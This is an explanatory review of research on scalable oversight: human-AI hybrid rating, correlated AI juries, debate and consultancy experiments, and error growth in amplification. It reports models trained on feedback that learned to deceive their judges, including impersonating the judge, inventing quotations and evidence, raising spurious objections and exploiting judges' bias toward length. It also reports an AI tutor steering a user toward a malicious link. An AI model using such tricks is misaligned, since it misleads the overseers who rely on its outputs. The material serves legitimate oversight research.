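The last row shows over-reliance, where people follow wrong AI advice when they would have judged better alone. Reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right. But the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, and on those participants did much worse than without help, which cancelled most of the gains.

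Participants can simply agree with an explanation that ends in a verdict, but they have to draw their own conclusion from quotations alone. The quotations were also copied word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI had misinterpreted them.

Participants over-relied on the AI despite several warnings that its output could be misleading. Jain and colleagues also tried doubling the hourly pay of participants who got at least 80% of their ratings right, but this didn't reduce over-reliance.

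They then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. However, people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement over 89.3%.

In a later round, when participants had had more practice, they judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly without help, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Participants had probably become better at finding and weighing evidence themselves, so they gained less from the AI's searches. Following its verdicts could also lower their accuracy more than before, since anyone who copied all of them would score only 60.5%.

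Hybridisation still worked when participants had no help, reaching 90.3%. Developers who use this method would have to keep testing both the cut-off and the form of help as their raters and models improve.

### A wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tried hybridisation on a much more varied set of 1,886 questions, covering factual knowledge, reading, reasoning and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini and more than 400 online participants answered them. The researchers dropped one subset that was too easy for the AI, used part of the rest to choose cut-offs, and tested on the remaining 952 questions.

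The AI answered 68.9% of these correctly, and the participants' majority vote 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Always trusting whichever was right would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but hybridisation achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes, and on the deception questions the AI was no more likely to be highly confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

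People also struggled with the questions where the AI had low confidence. On 122 such questions, the majority vote of unaided participants was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people had beaten the AI by almost 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about. Low AI confidence is therefore a reason to ask a person only if people find those items easier than the AI does.

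Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on these 122 questions. In "top-2 assistance", participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised the average participant's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the others it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Even when the AI's answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

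In "subtask delegation", the model split a question into smaller ones and answered them. Participants had to answer those on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows people's majority votes, both with and without help.

| Task (number of questions) | People alone | Top-2 assistance | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
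| Finding facts on the web (20) | 45% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| Reading long stories (16) | 38% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 28% | 24% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 50% | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Very difficult expert questions (11) | 0% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Detecting deception (17) | 53% | 76% | 0% | 82% |

Each task had so few questions that the percentages are only a rough guide. The science questions always listed the correct answer first, which may also have affected the results.

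Subtasks helped when a question needed several facts that a person could look up separately. They worked badly on science questions that required considering several constraints at once. On the deception questions, every final answer was wrong. (The paper's introduction describes this as a change of zero points, but its tables give an accuracy of zero.) In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

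People may still be useful for detecting deception. In the conversations with AI tutors, they caught some attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an attempt to persuade the user to find a researcher's email address. The AI was better at catching technical threats, such as disguised links. Developers could divide items between people and the AI by type of threat instead of by confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern while reviewing the mistakes afterwards, so it needs testing on new conversations.

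The amount of human work needed also depends on how well an AI's confidence identifies its mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 AI agents on questions about patient records. Two were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for the first agent and 29.6% for the second. Choosing the slightly less accurate agent would therefore save 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

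### Why a majority of five falls short

Developers can also try to make the human side stronger by combining several people's judgements. If five people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. That would have beaten the AI fact-checker's 87.7%. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence from people with almost exactly this accuracy, but the majority vote reached only 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same round, which is still well short of 90%.)

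Uneven difficulty could explain much of the shortfall. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the other half, which averages 75%. A majority vote of five people is then right almost every time on the easy half but only 59% of the time on the hard half, or about 80% overall.

Shared errors would have a similar effect. Suppose people are right on 87.5% of four fifths of the sentences. When they check the rest, a misleading web page comes up first, so they are right on only 25% of those. Their average accuracy is again 75%. A majority vote of five people is right on 98% of the first group and 10% of the second, or about 81% overall.

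With five raters, these two cases look almost the same. With 101, the majority would be right about 92% of the time in the first case but stay near 80% in the second, because almost every vote on a misleading sentence would be wrong. Developers therefore need to know why their raters disagree with the correct answers before paying for more raters. If a shared error is the cause, better sources or training will help more than extra votes.

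### Juries of AI judges

AI judges are cheap, so developers can ask several models to vote, but the models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

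Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Nine judges with φ = 0.39 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

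Agreement among such judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries of three small models that checked answers against a reference solution. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

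People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the same kinds of question were worth between four and six independent votes. But the "correct" answer in this test was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, which gives people an advantage. Some of the models' shared errors may be cases where the models consistently disagreed with the average reader.

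If people make different mistakes from AI judges, adding a person to an AI jury could help more than adding another model, even if the person is less accurate. Kohli leaves open whether mixed juries would work better.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from more fields than any one expert has. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be certain that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how developers can use experts' judgements that an answer is wrong to measure an AI's accuracy.

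The method is for questions with a fixed list of K possible answers and an expert for each. Developers pick an expert at random and ask whether the answer in that expert's field is correct. The expert either confirms the answer, which settles the question, or rules it out. The developers then check how often the AI chose an answer that an expert ruled out.

Suppose each question has four possible answers. If the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and there is a one in three chance that the expert ruled out that one. If the AI chose the ruled-out answer in 10% of cases, it was therefore wrong in about 30%, and its accuracy is about 70%. In general,

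accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2),

where q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer. Here this is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out an answer provides less information than giving the correct one, so developers need more judgements that rule out an answer. To match the precision of n correct answers, they need n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) of them, where K is the number of options and accuracy is the fraction of questions the AI gets right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, matching 100 correct answers takes about 386 of these judgements with four options and about 1,243 with ten.

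The method also magnifies experts' mistakes. Suppose the answer was correct in 2% of the cases where an expert said "no". The AI would then appear to choose ruled-out answers 11.2% of the time instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to about 66%. The method also requires the list to contain the correct answer, which nobody can guarantee for a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of problem.

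Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy as a training signal. Their software searched for better ways to organise an AI agent's work, keeping designs with higher estimated accuracy, and the resulting agents improved. In this method, people add knowledge without being better than the AI at the whole task. The developers don't have to predict which expert to trust, because each expert answers only within their own field.

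### People as the source of values

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become better overall. People may resist attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI raters. A capable AI might also deliberately sabotage the rating process, and society has much more experience deciding when to trust people than when to trust AI. Finally, they consider people more accurate by definition on questions about what people want, because people are the source of human values.

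On this view, a value has to be one that people actually hold. If nobody would endorse an AI's decision, even after careful thought, the decision doesn't follow human values, however good the AI's reasoning was. A person's quick answer can still be wrong, because people can misjudge the consequences of a choice, contradict themselves or answer carelessly when in a hurry.

One reply is that people can be the source of values without being consulted on every decision. Suppose a city asks a committee of residents how much a transit plan should favour people who will live there in 40 years. A sufficiently capable AI could predict the committee's decision from what it knows about the members and the arguments they would hear. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting adds nothing. A real meeting may even be less safe than the prediction, because an AI could manipulate the people in it.

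But establishing that the predictions are accurate requires asking real people. If an AI correctly predicts all 300 of a random sample of committee decisions, developers can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such decisions wrong. A few hundred meetings could then replace many thousands. Developers would have to repeat the test, because it would reveal little about new kinds of decision and because people's values change. Jain and colleagues expect people's role to shift this way, from rating individual outputs to writing principles for AI raters and checking their work.

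Even if an AI could accurately predict what a committee of residents would decide, someone would still have to choose which conditions the prediction should assume. The residents might favour one plan if they heard from an economist first and another if they heard from a bus driver first. One response is to give people more time, expert advice and AI help in spotting contradictions. Another is to have the AI look for values that stay the same however the committee hears the arguments, since no set of conditions is neutral. Both require a value judgement about which influences on people's decisions are legitimate.

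## Do judges stay accurate when models are trained to convince them?

A model can influence a judge through the style and order of its arguments as well as their content, and training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Even if help from AI critics or debaters makes a judge more accurate, the judge may not stay accurate once the models have been trained to win.

Suppose a judge picks the right answer 60% of the time alone, and 75% after reading a debate between models that haven't been trained to debate. Training the models could raise this to 85% if they mainly learn to find better evidence, or lower it to 50% if they mainly learn which tricks work on the judge. Developers can't tell from the 75% which to expect.

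### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. A consultant forced to defend a wrong answer may be less useful than a model in ordinary use. Elasky and colleagues prefer a baseline called "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

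Experiments between 2022 and 2024, reviewed by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, gave mixed results. Most used questions about long stories. In 2022, short debates did not make people more accurate. A year later, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people who could quote from a story hidden from the judge, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported good results with stronger AI debaters, again with a hidden story. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. An early attempt to train debaters brought no significant gain in judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and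 Michael, 2024) reported one. The hidden texts and the strength of the debaters explain much of this pattern. Quotations from a hidden story give the judge new facts, so the judge can become more accurate without getting better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues ran debates without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate and chose a statement before and after reading it. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

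| What people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultancy session | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with several people's verdicts combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from a single debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The improvement on related points was not.

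Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so several of these figures are close to chance. The single-debate result corresponds to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, a range that includes 50%. The group also happened to start well below chance, which left more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but a difference of that size between such small groups could also be luck. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

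Confidence after a debate was a useful guide to accuracy. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. This may be why weighting votes by confidence gave the best result. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62–63% when small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate.

### AI judges in the same debates

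The AI judges already knew most of the facts, so debate had less to teach them.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant.

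Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject, to make them more like the mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before a debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

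AI judges on panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had a wrong answer. The pattern reversed in panels of three different models, where lone judges abandoned right answers in 19% of cases and wrong ones in 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered accuracy in panels of identical models.

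### How far rhetoric moves a verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much presentation alone can change people's verdicts. They built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants had not read the stories, and each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

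- anchoring, which arranges the argument so that an early claim frames the rest
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds one more supporting reason
- logical fallacies, such as presenting two options as if there were no others
- technical or legal jargon that adds nothing to the argument.

On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers gave the techniques to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the other side, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

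Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the empty jargon. Such rebuttals are the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. But a model trained on thousands of verdicts might find techniques that work better than these four.

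Exposing a manipulative technique might weaken it. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulating side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants were asked which side was manipulating them after they gave their verdict, and those who had already rejected an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

People were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not fully explain this difference, because the accuser spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier to solve.

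### Models that learned to mislead their raters

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model would learn to mislead people without such instructions. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run the programs on tests they wrote themselves.

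Training made people approve more outputs but barely increased the share that were correct. People also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
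| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges were no less careful with programs written after training. They spent slightly longer on them and ran slightly more tests. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, pick misleading quotations and keep its arguments consistent. The programming model's code had become harder to read, and wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote. Training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, which were the kind judges tended to write.

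*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the stories so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer. The reward models were never given the stories. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could only learn to sound right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Jiaxin Wen, the 2024 study's first author, replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

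Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on story questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain with the other reward model. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

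The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore poor estimates for tasks that a model can learn and a reward model can check. They may be more relevant to problems beyond human ability, where the judge's approval depends only weakly on whether an answer is right. Even there, a highly capable model might know the right answer and be able to argue for it, unlike the model in the experiment.

### Training with an opponent

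In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, no opponent could tell the judge that a quotation was invented. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, added an opponent during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the same model playing both Alice and Bob:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
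3. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Training never changes the judge.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice began slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice based on them. In another comparison run, they trained Alice without Bob, which is ordinary AI feedback.

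| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising |
| AI judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Taking AI feedback as the baseline and correct answers as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered by debate was

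(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

This share is large, but the gap is small. The share is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if the ceiling had been one point higher, and 57% if it had been one point lower.

The steadier accuracy after the peak may matter more than the extra two points. Kenton and colleagues found that without Bob, the judge's approval rose throughout training even as Alice's answers got worse. Developers who have no correct answers to check against would see only the rising approval, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

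Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is calculated from four counts:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. A judge who accepts nearly everything, including 69 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones, is still correct 71% of the time but scores only 0.14. The judge's coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained without Bob, and stayed stable for much longer when she trained with him.

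When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to deceive the judge in fairly crude ways. She inserted comments into her solutions that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained with Bob, she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but impersonation did not become common. The researchers don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents, or why.

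### Why Bob needed a word limit

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. This also ruins Alice's training, because if the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, she receives the same low reward for both and has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore set a word limit on critiques, ranging from 50 to 150 words across runs, and reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded it. The limit kept the two sides balanced, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. At 150 words, Bob was already using bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will normally end with the players exploiting the judge unless developers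 restrict them in a similar way.

Telling Bob to be honest did not help. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because helping Alice win lowered his own reward. When he was told to attack as strongly as possible, he ended up behaving the same way.

Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, and became good at it, when the researchers trained him separately on that task using the correct answers. But he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

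The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words to explain its verdict. Alice exploited it faster when she trained alone. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading problems, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Her rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn did not make the debate more honest.

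In another variation, the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions instead of assessing one, and Alice learned to exploit it faster. The judge seemed to choose partly on features unrelated to correctness. This is relevant to ordinary RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons.

### Critics that attack everything

In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate. But according to Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The critic attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In a version with more turns, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

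A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts 20% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Training can still favour correct solutions because they remain more likely to be rewarded, although the gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 18. But the judge now rejects 80% of correct solutions, so its verdicts would be little use to anyone deciding whether to trust an answer.

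Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training, and that the judge could already assess them well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially limited the model's reasoning. A model with little mathematics left to learn might gain more from learning to persuade. The length of the critiques may also be part of the explanation. In both experiments, the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, but Wells and colleagues let it write up to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words) at a time, while Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to 150 words.

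Researchers disagree about whether developers need to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues found that using an untrained critic did no better than AI feedback without a critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. They also cite Gould and others, who imitated training by picking the best of many attempts. Critiques improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little.

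### Untrained critics make the opposite mistake

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels but did not train on those labels. A strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in open consultancy, and it rejected correct solutions about as often.

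When these critics erred, they usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing a flaw in a right one. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more serious error for training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the experiments that trained critics to win, however, the critics shifted towards claiming flaws that did not exist. A developer who designed safeguards around an untrained critic's errors could therefore be guarding against the wrong kind of error once training began.

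Critics can also lead judges to do less of their own reasoning. In one of the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what each side had said. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and reported that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

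Rebuttals made almost no difference in the May experiments. Where debate helped, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found that a rebuttal didn't help their standard judge. It helped only when they weakened the judge and trained the debaters against it.

### When the judge's errors are predictable

Predictable errors are especially dangerous in a debate because a debater can exploit them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and enlarging a jury will not correct an error that all its members share.

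High average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a debate splits a claim into ten parts, splits one of those into ten more, and then splits one of those into ten, so that it can end at any of 1,000 small questions. The judge answers 99% of such questions correctly but always gets the other 1% wrong. If the debate ended at a random question, a dishonest debater could exploit an error only 1% of the time. But if the errors are spread independently, the chance that the judge gets at least one of the 1,000 questions wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A dishonest debater who knows where the errors are and can steer the debate to one of them will almost always win.

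Obfuscated arguments work because the honest debater can't find the flaw, but here the honest debater may know exactly where it is and still lose because the judge doesn't accept the explanation. The theoretical guarantees for debate don't remove this risk, since they assume the judgements people would give are correct.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with varied members could help. Mixed AI panels did better in experiments by Carro and colleagues, which is early evidence for this. But those panels also differed in the personas the researchers gave them, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. The debaters defended fixed statements and had no training in steering a debate towards a jury's weak points. A jury that does well on average may still have an error that all its members share.

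### What a decisive test would need

No experiment described here combined human judges, debaters trained to win, and tasks without an answer key. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues trained the debaters but used AI judges and mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues had people judge trained models, but those people heard only one side.

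Suitable tasks would include reviewing research proposals and finding the weak points of a transit plan. Researchers would still need to measure accuracy. They could have a panel of experts spend weeks on a sample of the answers, and keep the panel's findings from the debaters, the judges and the reward model until training was over. This would work for questions of fact and engineering, but not for value judgements.

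The debaters would have to learn from people's verdicts. A reward model could stand in for people in most debates, as long as the researchers kept updating it with new verdicts. The debaters should choose their own answers, and each should be able to respond to everything the other said. The researchers would also train an open consultant, using as much computation and as many human verdicts as they used for the debaters.

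New judges would then assess debates and consultancy sessions from the beginning, middle and end of training. The researchers would separately count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, because a trained critic can reduce one error while increasing the other. The test would also have to be much larger than earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, it would need about 1,250 judgements at each stage, compared with the 92 used for the main debate result by Carro and colleagues.

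If judges became less accurate with the consultant but not with the debaters, the presence of an opponent probably protected them. If accuracy rose and then fell in both conditions, debate might still be useful for a limited amount of training. But developers would have to use tasks that experts can check to find out when to stop training, and then assume that the same stopping point holds for tasks that nobody can check.

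## What does each round of training pass on to the next model?

Each new model learns from a judge's verdicts, then helps to produce the verdicts that train its successor. Even when the verdicts are mostly right, small errors can grow over successive rounds, and a model can pick up habits that nobody meant to teach it.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a question splits into two subquestions, each of these splits into two more, and so on. An answer is right only if both answers beneath it are right and are combined without mistakes. If the answers at the bottom are right 99% of the time and err independently, the accuracy of the top answer falls to about 72% after five levels, because all 32 bottom answers have to be right.

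Voting can prevent most of this. If three copies of the model answer each bottom question independently, at least two are right 99.97% of the time.

| Levels | Bottom answers needed | Accuracy with one copy | Accuracy with three independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 72% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.003% | 74% |

But copies of one model share many of their errors. If half of the errors fall on questions that every copy gets wrong, voting raises accuracy at the bottom level only to about 99.5%, and accuracy after five levels is 85% instead of 99%. The overlap may be even larger, since nine different models in the jury experiment described earlier were worth only about two independent votes.

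The vote can also go wrong. Numerical answers are easy to count, but when the answers are plans or arguments, someone has to decide which is best. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, recall a limit that the mathematician John von Neumann noticed for circuits built from unreliable parts. If the step that combines three copies errs at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than a single copy. Even a combining step that errs 1% of the time doesn't help copies that are already right 99% of the time.

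### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, combines several copies of a model that usually behaves well into a system that behaves well more often. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote on which proposals to approve, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval.

Suppose each of the three copies has a 1% chance of behaving harmfully. Two or more do so only 0.03% of the time, but exactly one does about 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies can't recognise the bad proposal, the system picks it in a third of those cases, and the overall risk is still 1%. If they recognise it half of the time, the risk falls to about 0.5%. The scheme therefore reduces risk only if good copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals.

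This improvement has to outweigh the errors that amplification adds. If each answer needs two subanswers, a 1% risk of failure becomes about 2%. A vote that fails only when two copies fail together would bring this down to 0.12%, so the system would become more capable and more reliable. A vote that only halves the risk would bring it back to 1%. Criticising each other also takes time that the copies could have spent on the task. Christiano thought a good balance was plausible but far from certain.

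The scheme assumes that a harmful copy is no more capable than the others. A much more capable copy could propose something whose danger the others can't see. The scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every question, because voting makes failure more likely on any question where most copies fail.

The danger also depends on how the next model learns. A model that imitates a team copies the team's rare disastrous actions too. But in reinforcement learning with rewards from 0 to 1, a judge who fails 1% of the time changes an action's average reward by at most 0.01, so training should still steer the model away from very bad actions.

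Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Voting corrected errors in a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and using an AI judge to select answers improved results on software tasks. Neither experiment trained a new model on the selected answers and then repeated the process.

### Overseers that meet unfamiliar cases

Models usually become less accurate under distribution shift, when their inputs differ from the examples they trained on. In a training loop, the models themselves cause this shift. Christiano and colleagues had to keep retraining the model that imitates the person because its helper kept changing. In OpenAI's book summariser, each model trained on summaries written by an earlier model but then had to work with its own.

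An overseer faces the same problem, and training makes it worse by removing the flaws that the overseer can see. Suppose a model's code contains 100 flaws, 90 of a familiar kind and 10 of an unfamiliar kind. A critic catches 90% of the familiar flaws and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 83. If training removes each kind of flaw at the rate the critic catches it, 9 familiar flaws and 8 unfamiliar ones remain. The same critic now catches only about 57% of the flaws, down from 83%.

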